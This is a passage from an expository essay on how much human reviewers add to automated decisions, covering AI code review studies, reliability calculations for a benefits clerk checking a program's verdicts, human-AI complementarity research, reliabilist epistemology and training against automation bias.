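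Automated reviewers could hide a decline in the same way by catching faults that people now miss. That would be good for the software, but human approval would be less informative than before. Programmers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues looked for such repairs. They found that after an AI-written change, programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week. However, they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The researchers could not tell whether a given fix repaired the change that came before it.

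The flat rates are still useful evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reverts would probably have jumped if the company had begun merging large numbers of changes that failed immediately. They are little help in detecting security holes that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. He and colleagues therefore say that they found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some harm to quality.

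### Who submits the code, and who explains it

The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its developers' use of the tools, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. It counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than the author had formally reviewed it. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others.

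This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, probably because a few people submit a great deal of AI-written code and receive little review, while for most contributors it makes no difference whether AI wrote the code. The review rate was lowest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. As in the company, the amount of code per person seems to matter more than any special trust in AI.

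Reviewers have also begun to use AI for the review itself. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. When an AI tool had posted comments on a pull request, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. This is encouraging, but self-reports can be wrong, as when the pilots in the simulator experiments remembered seeing cues that had not been there.

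Checking an AI's comments is also less work than checking the code. If a tool posts three comments, a developer can verify all three and still miss a fault the tool did not flag, an error of omission. If she relies on an AI's summary to understand the change, she may judge the code by that summary. The benefits clerk would be in the same position if she stopped opening bank statements and read a second program's description of them. She would have more time for each claim, but she would learn of the insurance payout only if that program had described it correctly.

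## How much reliability does a reviewer add?

If an office knew how often its clerk approves right verdicts and how often she approves wrong ones, it could calculate how much to believe a verdict she has approved. It could also calculate whether her review leads to more right decisions than the program would make alone. The two calculations can give opposite answers about whether her review helps.

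### The chance that an approved verdict is right

Let *p* be the program's accuracy, *a* the clerk's correct approval rate and *b* her false approval rate. The program is right and the clerk approves on a share *pa* of all claims. The program is wrong and she approves anyway on a share (1 − *p*)*b*. Together these make up all the approved verdicts, so:

chance that an approved verdict is right = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

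If the program is right nine times in ten, the odds that a verdict is right are 9 to 1 before review. The clerk's approval multiplies those odds by *a* ÷ *b*, where *a* is the probability that she approves a right verdict and *b* the probability that she approves a wrong one. If she is as likely to approve wrong verdicts as right ones, the odds stay the same and her approval gives no evidence that the verdict is right. If she is more likely to approve wrong verdicts, her approval is a reason to doubt the verdict.

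Suppose the program judges 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. A token reviewer approves every verdict apart from an occasional accidental rejection. An over-trusting reviewer catches a few errors, and an attentive one catches most of them but also rejects some correct verdicts.

| Reviewer | *a* | *b* | Right verdicts approved | Wrong verdicts approved | Approved verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
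| Token | 99% | 99% | 891 | 99 | 90.0% |
| Over-trusting | 99% | 80% | 891 | 80 | 91.8% |
| Attentive | 95% | 30% | 855 | 30 | 96.6% |

The over-trusting clerk stops a fifth of the program's errors, but her approval raises the odds that an output is correct only from 9 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The attentive clerk's approval raises them to more than 28 to 1. The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County followed wrong labels only somewhat less often than right ones, so their agreement multiplied the odds that a label was right by about 1.2.

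### The outsider's mistaken confidence

A claimant who reads that a member of staff reviewed her refusal doesn't know which of these clerks reviewed it. If she assumes it was the attentive one, she will expect 3.4% of approved verdicts to be wrong. If it was the token reviewer, 10% are wrong, which is 99 of the 990 verdicts that clerk approves rather than the 34 or so she would expect.

If she thinks the two kinds of clerk are equally likely, she should be about 93% confident that an approved verdict is right. That figure is too high for one kind of clerk and too low for the other.

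Extra signatures can make the error worse. If two attentive clerks approve a verdict and their mistakes are unrelated, the odds that it is correct rise to about 90 to 1, a probability of 98.9%. But if the second clerk signs because she sees the first signature, her approval adds nothing. In both cases, a claimant who hears that two people checked the verdict will probably believe it more firmly.

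The office can find out how reliable its approved verdicts are without estimating *a* and *b*. It could draw 200 approved claims at random and give them to someone who has seen neither the program's verdicts nor the clerk's, with plenty of time to decide them again. If that person is accurate, she should find about 7 errors if the clerk's review was attentive and about 20 if it was token. The office could then print the result in its letter.

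### Counting the verdicts she changes

The formula covers only the verdicts that the clerk approves. When there are just two possible verdicts, changing one reverses it, so an override either corrects a mistake or creates one. The share of all final verdicts that are right is:

total accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

The next table shows both measures for the same three clerks, first with the program that is right 90% of the time and then with one that is right 99% of the time.

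| Reviewer | Program 90% right: approved verdicts right | Program 90% right: all final verdicts right | Program 99% right: approved verdicts right | Program 99% right: all final verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 90.0% | 89.2% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Over-trusting | 91.8% | 91.1% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Attentive | 96.6% | 92.5% | 99.7% | 94.8% |

With the weaker program, the attentive clerk does best of the three on both measures. In every 1,000 verdicts, she corrects 70 wrong ones and reverses 45 right ones. With the token reviewer, the office does slightly worse than the program alone, because her slips reverse nine right verdicts for every wrong one.

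With the better program, the attentive clerk does the most harm, even though the verdicts she approves are almost always right. The program gets 100 of 10,000 claims wrong. She corrects 70 of those errors but overturns 495 (5%) of the 9,900 right verdicts. The office therefore issues 525 wrong decisions, where the program alone would have issued 100.

The measures differ because the 495 correct verdicts she spoiled are all among the 565 she changed, rather than among those she approved. This means 88% of the verdicts she changed had been right. A claimant can be very confident in a verdict she approved, but one whose verdict she overturned should probably appeal. Gaube and colleagues warn that their framework has to allow for oversight that itself introduces inaccuracies.

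The clerk rejects wrong verdicts 14 times as often as right ones, so her overrides reduce errors only while the program's accuracy is below about 93.3%, or 14 right verdicts for every wrong one. Above that accuracy, overriding at the same rates adds more errors than it removes. A real clerk might overturn fewer verdicts as the program improved, but she would then probably miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

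Total accuracy also counts all errors equally. If most of the clerk's mistaken overrides turned refusals into grants, the office would lose money, but fewer tenants would wrongly lose their benefit. Some offices might accept that trade-off.

### Complementarity

The attentive clerk improves on a program that is right 90% of the time, but that alone doesn't show that the two belong together. She might do better still without it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, say that a human and a machine achieve complementarity on a set of cases when:

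*L*(team) < the smaller of *L*(human) and *L*(machine)

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of error such as the share of wrong answers. If the clerk gets 88% of claims right unaided, she and the program achieve complementarity, because their combined 92.5% is higher than either gets alone. If she gets 94% right unaided, they don't achieve it, and the office would make fewer errors by switching the program off.

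Complementarity doesn't always require choosing between two answers. Averaging two estimates might produce a better one, or a doctor and a machine might exchange information and reach a diagnosis that neither first proposed. But the clerk must either grant or refuse, so she and the program can be right more often together than either is alone only if she knows when to side with it.

Ferrario and colleagues use complementarity to explain when an outsider may believe what such a pair produces. They extend computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek developed for computers, to the human and the machine working together under fixed rules. A patient, manager or regulator is justified in accepting the pair's output if the way the human and machine work together is reliable for that task. A record of complementarity is evidence of this reliability because it suggests that the human or the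 machine alone would have been less reliable. The extension partly answers Schmidt and Blatt's complaint that the theory assesses the computer and leaves out its user.

Evidence that a person and a program do better together than either does alone (complementarity) is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that their verdicts are reliable. Nobody can improve on a perfect program, yet a clerk who simply followed one would be reliable. A program that is right 55% of the time and a clerk who is right 60% of the time might reach 65% together, which is complementarity, but they would still be wrong on more than a third of claims. The clerk with the 99% program does worse with it overall than the program does alone, but the verdicts she approves are more reliable than the program's. An outsider who knows that she approved a verdict can therefore judge its reliability better than the pair's overall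 record alone would allow.

Some of Ferrario and colleagues' examples show that reliability and complementarity do not always go together. A forensic examiner compares recordings of robbery calls with suspects' voices, helped by a speaker recognition tool that she uses only under conditions in which it has been validated. The two usually agree, so together they do only slightly better than the better of the two would alone, but the laboratory's strict procedures make the results dependable. A mathematics student, by contrast, works with a free language model that often makes mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations and checks them against his textbooks, and he and the model regularly correct each other. A friend who knows this has some reason to accept their joint answers, but would have little reason to accept the model's alone.

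An office can't calculate a record of complementarity until it knows the correct answers, so the clerk can't use the record to decide the claim in front of her. The office must also have recorded what she would have decided alone, which few offices do. The record may go out of date when a supplier updates the program or the clerk's habits change, and a good average can hide a group of claims on which the clerk and the program together do badly.

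Complementarity also ignores how large the improvement is and how much work it takes. Ferrario and colleagues therefore propose a net gain:

net gain = (the smaller of *L*(human) and *L*(machine) − *L*(team)) − *λc*

The cost of working together is *c*, and *λ* is the smallest improvement an institution will accept per unit of cost. Suppose the clerk alone gets 88% of claims right, so the program, at 90%, is the better of the two. If she spends 5 minutes on each of 1,000 claims, the pair avoids 25 errors in 5,000 minutes, or one per 200 minutes. An office that requires one avoided error per 100 minutes will reject the arrangement, while an office willing to spend up to 300 minutes per avoided error will keep it.

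Ferrario and colleagues suggest that high-risk institutions such as hospitals might set *λ* high because they want to limit the time spent on interaction. One could as easily argue that hospitals should set it low, since they have more reason to spend time avoiding errors. Ferrario and colleagues require institutions to report and justify whatever value they choose. They also advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal target, because organisations would then pursue a relative score and neglect the reliability of the whole process.

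### How often pairs beat the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

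People with an AI did much better than people without one (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Both findings can be true of the same product. A supplier could truthfully tell the benefits office that clerks make fewer mistakes with its program, without mentioning that the program makes even fewer on its own.

The average includes two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments varied only the task, keeping the participant pool, the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same.

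| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The bird and hotel results fit this well. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. Across the other experiments, some of the pattern may also arise because a more accurate machine leaves a person more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct.

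The results are not very encouraging for the benefits office. Combinations showed a loss in performance on tasks where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as the clerk does. They showed an apparent gain on tasks such as writing or making images, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

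The pooled figures do not predict what will happen in any one office. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. They also left out tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone, where a partnership might be most valuable. Journals' preference for positive findings seems unlikely to have produced the loss, since it would favour experiments in which people and AI did well together.

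Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found much the same thing. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measure of the AI by itself, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The loss looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap.

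Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Designers could test this approach, but the result doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. The new analysis also needs more checking than the old one, because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

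### Very accurate aids

The losses matter more as machines improve. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, draws on a 2025 paper about highly reliable decision aids by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey. It argues that the old worry was that people would follow a faulty machine, and the new one is that they will overrule a correct one. In one study it cites, experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from scans correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for an AI. In such cases, people do better with the machine's help but usually still do worse than the machine alone.

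In-Mind proposes that reviewers feel a need to contribute, underestimate how accurate the machine is, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. The last explanation is doubtful as a general rule, because the Greek teachers deferred to the same wrong mark at least as much when it was attributed to an algorithm as when it was attributed to a colleague.

People may also find it hard to follow a machine they know is imperfect. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, gave 36 people a system to help them detect financial fraud. They told three groups that it was 100%, 90% and 80% reliable respectively, and told a fourth group nothing about its reliability. Only people who believed it was perfect followed it systematically. Each group had only about nine people, so the experiment can't show precisely how reliance changes with the stated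 reliability.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes a similar shortfall among people who compared faces with help from a simulated facial recognition system. The average participant improved with it but remained less accurate than the system alone. Some of the shortfall came from system errors that people failed to correct, and some from correct answers that they overturned. However, 46.3% of participants equalled or beat the system.

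Participants who trusted the system improved more than those who did not, although they also seemed more likely to accept its errors. In the benefits office, such trust would raise both *a* and *b*. Suppose the attentive clerk comes to trust the 99% program more and now approves 99% of right verdicts and 50% of wrong ones. Total accuracy rises from 94.8% to 98.5%, because she overturns far fewer right verdicts. Her approval becomes slightly less informative, as the share of approved verdicts that are right falls from 99.7% to 99.5%.

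### More use, less accuracy

Organisations sometimes add a reviewer to make people willing to use a machine. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether this works and how it affects accuracy. The researchers asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. Each pupil's profile listed nine facts, such as family circumstances and favourite subject. Participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points. The researchers made sure the two estimates for each pupil were almost identical.

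Some participants had to submit the model's estimate unchanged, and others could adjust it. The first group chose the model 66% of the time. Permission to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points, so the prospect of oversight made the model more attractive. But the adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 points. People who could adjust were still more confident in what they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

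The participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, but they were slightly less likely to adjust the worst ones. They left 40% of the worst quarter unchanged, those at least 26 points from the truth, compared with 36% of the rest. Approval therefore counts slightly against an estimate here, which is unusual. An estimate had a 25% chance of being among the worst to begin with, and about a 27% chance once a participant had left it unchanged.

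The experiment made it hard for reviewers to improve on the model, because they saw the same facts as the model, had no special expertise and never learned whether they had been right. They could not distinguish a pupil who did far better than her profile suggested from any other pupil with that profile. The clerk could do much better, because she has a bank statement that can show her when the program is wrong. Even so, Sele and Chugunova show that frequent intervention does not prove that oversight is useful. Their participants still wanted a person to monitor important automated decisions, giving an average of 75 on a scale from "never" to "always".

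### Keeping the two judgements apart

In most of these experiments, the person saw the machine's answer and then decided whether to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a procedure that doesn't require anyone to evaluate the machine's advice. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

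The study used 10 existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on subjects including skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews. It simulated the procedure by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI. On average, the procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. It did better in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

The people with advice mostly kept their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad, but only weakly. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right and 53% of those in which it was wrong. They were worse than the people with advice at rejecting its mistakes, but did better overall because the AI was right more often than not.

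By these rounded figures, the people with advice were right in about 52% of disagreements, while the tiebreakers and the AI were each right in about 62%. On average, the procedure seems to have recovered what people lost by rejecting good advice, but it did not do clearly better than the AI alone. Results differed between tasks, and in some the procedure beat the AI.

Separate judgements still help people decide how far to believe an answer. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, and in roughly 85% of those where the first person had independently agreed with it. The gain is modest because people and the AI often made the same mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated, agreement would have been much stronger evidence.

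The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also needs people with some skill. On hotel reviews, which unaided people judged correctly only 51% of the time, it did worse than advice that came with certain kinds of explanation. Berger and colleagues used past answers, so their tiebreakers didn't know that anyone had disagreed. A senior clerk who knows a file is in dispute may read it more carefully, or may guess which verdict came from the program and defer to it.

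## Over which cases should reliability be measured?

A program's accuracy depends on which claims the office counts. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 claims are familiar, such as those from tenants with one job and one lease, and the program judges 95% of them correctly. The other 100 are unfamiliar, such as those from people with seasonal work abroad or a lease shared with a former partner, and the program judges only 45% of them correctly.

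| Claims | Number | Right verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The clerk confirms a refusal on an unfamiliar claim without opening the file, and believes the claimant is not entitled to the benefit. If the relevant reliability figure is 90%, process reliabilism may well call her belief justified. If the relevant figure is 45%, her belief is more likely to be false than true.

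### The generality problem

Reliabilists face this choice with every belief, not only those that come from machines. Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a man called Smith who sees a maple tree near his house and believes it is there. A particular chain of events in his eyes and brain produced the belief, but something that happens only once has no success rate. Only a type of process, which can occur again, has one, and the process behind Smith's belief belongs to many types. Beddor lists several, including perception, vision, vision in good light, vision on a Tuesday afternoon, and forming a belief about a maple tree by sight while wearing clean Converse shoes. These types may differ in reliability, so a reliabilist has to explain which of them determines whether the belief is justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

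The clerk likewise forms the belief by believing the program, by believing it about an unfamiliar claim, and by believing it on a Tuesday.

One proposal is to use whichever type ordinary people would name. Beddor describes a study in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips from television crime dramas and asked how a character had reached a belief. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half the participants chose the same verb. Their answers suggest that people sort beliefs by how they were reached, using fairly broad types such as seeing or hearing.

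Jack Lyons looks to cognitive science instead. On his account, two beliefs come from the same type of process if the mind reached them by the same steps and the psychological variables that affect those steps, such as how the person divided her attention, had the same values. These types are much narrower, but they still exclude the shoes, which make no difference to how Smith's mind works.

### Buijsman's argument for a smaller range

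Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, separates the question of which type of process produced a belief from the question of which uses of that process to count. He thinks beliefs taken from machines show that reliabilists should count fewer uses than they usually do.

His argument concerns someone who believes whatever an AI system tells her and has little other evidence. He says this is common and cites quasi-automation and automation bias as examples. Automation bias fits better, because the sceptic with five seconds per claim forms no belief that could be justified or unjustified.

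Buijsman first argues that almost every machine-learning system is unreliable when measured over all its possible inputs. Most possible images are meaningless static, and image-recognition systems typically have no way to answer "I don't know". They can also fail on realistic images. In one experiment he cites, researchers changed the poses of vehicles in pictures, and the system got 97% of the possible poses wrong. It classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough and a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute.

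Yet people apparently get justified beliefs when they use such systems on suitable inputs. Buijsman concludes that failures on unsuitable inputs can't count against every belief a system produces.

The 90% figure for the benefits program already covers only real claims, and it is still a poor guide to the unfamiliar ones. So even a reliabilist who excludes inputs the program will never receive, such as a page of static, has reason to measure reliability over a smaller range of cases.

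### Why a narrower process doesn't help

Another reply is that the clerk uses two processes, a reliable one when she believes the program about familiar claims and an unreliable one when she believes it about unfamiliar claims. Buijsman answers that most leading solutions to the generality problem would treat these as a single process. Ordinary people would say in both cases that she believed the verdict because the program gave it. Her evidence is of the same kind each time, and her mind goes through the same steps, because nothing on her screen shows that a claim is unfamiliar.

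James Beebe's solution would separate the two. It divides a process by any factor that affects how often the process yields true beliefs, and familiarity is such a factor. Buijsman objects that the dividing would continue until each process was either always right or always wrong. Suppose someone tries to multiply positive whole numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. Beebe's solution would divide this method into one process for 2 × 2, which is always right, and another for all other cases, which is always wrong. A belief would then be justified exactly when it was true, so the theory would only separate true beliefs from false ones.

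A smaller range could lead to the same result if it covered only the cases a process gets right. Buijsman therefore requires a minimum size for the range and wants people to choose the range without looking at where the process succeeds.

His argument assumes that the clerk reacts to every verdict the same way. If the screen marked unfamiliar claims and she thought harder about those, her mental steps would differ, and she would be using two processes after all on Lyons's account.

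### Similar beliefs and similar inputs

Buijsman limits the range of cases in two ways, first to beliefs with similar content. He cites research that found image-recognition systems good at identifying teapots and hammers but bad at identifying screens and printers, so a system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether something it calls a printer is a printer. The range should include the cases where the process produced, or should have produced, that kind of belief.

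Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims deserve refusal. The program refuses 160 of them, misses the other 40, and refuses 60 claims that it should grant. That makes 100 errors, so it is still right 90% of the time overall. For a belief that someone is not entitled, Buijsman's first limit counts only the 260 claims that the program refused or should have refused. The program was right about 160 of these, or 62%.

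He includes the 40 missed claims because a process that often overlooks something is not reliable at detecting it. But those misses don't make any particular refusal less likely to be right. The share of refusals that are correct (160 out of 220, or 73%) is more useful to a claimant who has been refused.

The second limit is to inputs similar to the actual one. Buijsman suggests that researchers' existing measures of distance between inputs could help define similarity. One of them works like this:

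distance between two claims = (difference in income ÷ typical spread of incomes) + (difference in rent ÷ typical spread of rents) + …

The sum includes every feature in the claims. Dividing by the typical spread keeps features with large numbers, such as income, from dominating the distance. If two incomes differ by €300 and the typical spread is €600, income adds 0.5 to the distance. If the rents differ by €200 and the typical spread is €100, rent adds 2.

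The formula doesn't determine how distant a claim must be to stop counting, or which features to include. If the office records the amount of a person's income but not its source, a seasonal worker's claim may look close to thousands of familiar ones. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) also explains justification by whether similar beliefs are or would be true, and argues for understanding similarity flexibly. It admits that this approach is too generous to people who have excellent evidence for a belief but ignore it, such as a clerk who reads a document that clearly supports a refusal but issues the refusal only because a poor program recommended it.

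Reliability is also harder to measure over a narrow range of cases. If the 100 unfamiliar claims are of 20 different kinds, the office has about five of each. A program that is right 45% of the time would get at least four out of five right about 13% of the time, so the office could mistake a bad program for a good one. A wider range gives a steadier figure, but that figure may be less relevant to the claim in question.

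### Faces, and what counts as normal

Buijsman's main illustration is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, such software was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% for the worst-served group, and random guessing would be right about half the time. By Buijsman's measure, a user's belief could be justified when the photograph shows a white man and unjustified when it shows someone from the worst-served group, even if she reads both answers off the same screen in the same way.

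These figures are for software from 2018, so they don't show how accurate current systems are. Buijsman wrote in 2023 that facial recognition was still biased "to some extent".

He also uses faces to argue against the rival proposal to measure reliability over the cases that arise in normal conditions. The philosopher Peter Graham defines these as the conditions in which a process acquired its function. For eyesight, they are roughly the surroundings in which it evolved. For a machine, they might be the conditions in its training data, but developers can leave normal cases out of that data. Counting every face that people would ordinarily call normal doesn't work either, because the software did badly on many of those.

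The designers' intentions are no better guide to which cases should count, because designers may intend a system to do more or less than it can. Buijsman gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model that could handle many more tasks than its designers had expected.

### Two visitors to fake-barn country

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, argue for a much wider range of cases. They imagine a region full of barn façades, which look like barns from the front but have nothing behind them. By coincidence, all the yellow buildings there are real barns. Athena, who has long experience of barns, mistakes many of the façades for barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. Because it was yellow, she now believes that every yellow building is a barn, and in this region she is always right.

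If only local cases count, Fortuna's beliefs are justified and Athena's are not. Henderson and Horgan think the reverse is true. In their view, a process must be reliable across a wide range of possible environments, as Athena's is.

Their reason has to do with risk. As Henderson and Horgan explain in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge* (2013), training teaches someone to recognise a thing and also makes her automatically sensitive to signs that she may be about to go wrong. An experienced clerk may slow down when a lease looks odd, even before she can say why. Fortuna has only a rule about colour and no sense of when it might fail.

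Buijsman considers Henderson and Horgan's standard too strict. Following Graham, he points out that even ordinary perception can fail it. Some young birds recognise a parent partly by the red spot on its beak, which works in the nest but not in a laboratory full of cardboard cut-outs. The standard would also rule out most beliefs people form from machine-learning systems' outputs, including the clerk's beliefs about familiar claims. Henderson and Horgan could accept this and say that such systems are too risky to believe unless someone is watching for signs of trouble.

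Buijsman has two explanations of Fortuna's case. The first is that her success is accidental, and he requires non-accidental reliability. The second is that he selects the range of cases over which reliability is measured by how similar the buildings are, not by where they stand. A red façade differs from a yellow barn mainly in colour, so it probably belongs in the range, and a rule that looks only at colour will then do badly.

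Athena's case is harder for him. If fake-barn country is large and varied enough to fill the whole range, he accepts that her beliefs there are unjustified, although she may not be to blame for them. If it is small, the range also includes real barns elsewhere, so her beliefs are justified. The outcome depends on the size of the range, and he says only that it should be reasonably large but not too large.

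### Reliability by accident

Buijsman leaves a full account of accidental reliability to later work, but suggests that a process's reliability is not just luck if something has adjusted the process to the cases it handles, as evolution adjusts eyesight and training adjusts a machine.

Training can also produce rules like Fortuna's. Suppose every claim from one branch office in the program's training data was fraudulent, because a single gang used that branch. The program learns to refuse any claim with the branch's stamp, and is nearly always right while the gang is active. This success comes from training, so it is not accidental by Buijsman's test, even though the stamp itself has no bearing on whether a claimant is entitled.

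His requirement of similar inputs deals with this case better. An honest claim may carry the same stamp as a fraudulent one and differ from it mainly in the claimant's real circumstances, and the program would refuse it too. If the range includes plausible claims like this one, as well as those the branch happens to receive, the program will look much less reliable.

### Change after training

A system can also become unreliable without changing. Buijsman describes programs that predicted demand for products well until the COVID-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud-detection programs had learned to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but such purchases stopped being a useful sign of fraud when many customers began making them.

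A reliabilist must decide whether to measure reliability over only the present, the whole past, or some period in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the temporality problem and credits it to Matthew Frise, who observes that beliefs based on weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were 20 years ago.

Suppose the benefits program judges 1,000 claims a month and is right about 95% of them for ten months. The government then changes the income rules, and in the eleventh month the program is right about only 60%. Its accuracy over all eleven months is still almost 92%. A clerk who trusted that figure would be relying mostly on how well the program did under the old rules.

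Limiting the range to similar inputs doesn't solve this problem. Two claimants could submit identical forms and documents, one before the change and one after, and the same refusal could be right for the first and wrong for the second. The distance between their claims would be zero. Buijsman deliberately sets timing aside, so his proposal needs a further limit, such as counting only claims decided under the current rules.

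### Whether the reviewer belongs to the process

So far, the range has covered only the program's cases. But if Schmidt and Blatt are right that reliability also depends on who reads the output, the range must cover the clerk's responses too.

For the claimant, the process may extend further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sanford Goldberg's example of someone who forms a belief in a way that is not quite reliable enough and then tells a listener, who believes it too. Goldberg holds that the listener's belief is also unjustified, even if nothing went wrong in the listener's own thinking. If he is right, whether a claimant is justified in believing the office's letter depends on the reliability of both the program and the clerk.

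A clerk who confirms every verdict is part of this process in the sense that no decision leaves the office without her. But whatever range of cases we choose, the decisions are right exactly as often as the program is, so a reliabilist will get the same figures whether or not the process includes her. Her approval also doesn't indicate which kind of claim she approved.

A clerk who does respond to the file is also reliable only over a certain range of cases. Suppose she approves every right verdict and catches 30 of the 45 wrong ones on familiar claims, but none of the 55 wrong ones on unfamiliar claims, because she doesn't know those rules either. Of the verdicts she approves, about 98% are right on familiar claims and 45% on unfamiliar ones. If the office tested her by planting errors only in familiar claims, it would expect her to approve a third of all wrong verdicts, but she actually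 approves 70%.

She could also help without judging any verdict, as long as she can tell when a claim is unusual. Suppose she sends a specialist 80 of the 100 unfamiliar claims, along with 40 familiar ones that she mistakes for unfamiliar, and approves the rest without checking the verdicts. About 94% of the 880 verdicts she approves are right, compared with 90% if she had approved all 1,000. Henderson and Horgan value this sensitivity to risk in a trained person, and the program lacks it if it can't detect when a claim is unlike those it was trained on.

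For the 20 unfamiliar claims she fails to notice, the verdict still has only a 45% chance of being right. The people who made those claims may know better than anyone in the office that their circumstances are unusual. If the office refuses their claims, they have good reason to appeal, even though the letter says a member of staff reviewed the decision.

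## Can training, screen design or accountability make reviewers catch more errors?

An appeal comes only after the claimant has lost her benefit, so the office would rather have its clerk catch the mistake before then. Researchers have tried to help reviewers catch more errors by training them, holding them responsible, and changing what they see on the screen. A good remedy lowers the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approve without leading them to reject many right ones. Some experiments count only the wrong outputs that people caught, so a remedy that made people reject everything would get a perfect score. The people in these experiments also had time to check and were free to disagree with the machine, so the results don't carry over to quasi-automation.

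### Teaching people about the two errors

In another experiment for NASA, Skitka compared three ways of training people to use an automated aid. The 144 students who took part flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, while the aid announced events and gave directives on how to respond. It missed six events and gave six wrong directives. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

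Some students were told only that they could check the aid's directives against these instruments. Others were told that they must check every directive. The rest were also told that they must, and were taught that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what errors of omission and commission are, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
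| Told they could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Told they must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Told they must check, and taught about the two errors | 2.59 | 43% |

Only the lesson about errors made a significant difference. Skitka's results don't show why it worked when the order to check did not. Perhaps students who had heard of errors of commission knew what to look for, while the others treated checking as one more task during a busy flight.

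The lesson did not reduce errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of 6 across the whole experiment. A student who sees a wrong directive on the screen may remember to check the gauges, but nothing appears when the aid misses an event. A clerk with similar training might check the program's refusals more carefully and still let through the lease with the wrong address, because the program never flagged it.

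The improvement is useful but modest. Suppose a clerk approves every correct verdict from a program that is right 90% of the time. If training lowers the share of wrong verdicts she approves from 64% to 43%, the share of her approved verdicts that are correct rises from 93.4% to 95.4%. Skitka did not report whether the training also made students ignore correct directives. She tested them straight after it, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

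Recent studies add little evidence on whether training helps. Qazi and colleagues' trial with 44 physicians had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) piloted a lecture and a chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, and reports that such teaching has still had only limited evaluation.

### A second person and a reminder

Skitka tested two other remedies in the same experiment. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which had no effect on either kind of error. Because the word appeared whether the directive was right or wrong, it didn't help them decide which ones to check.

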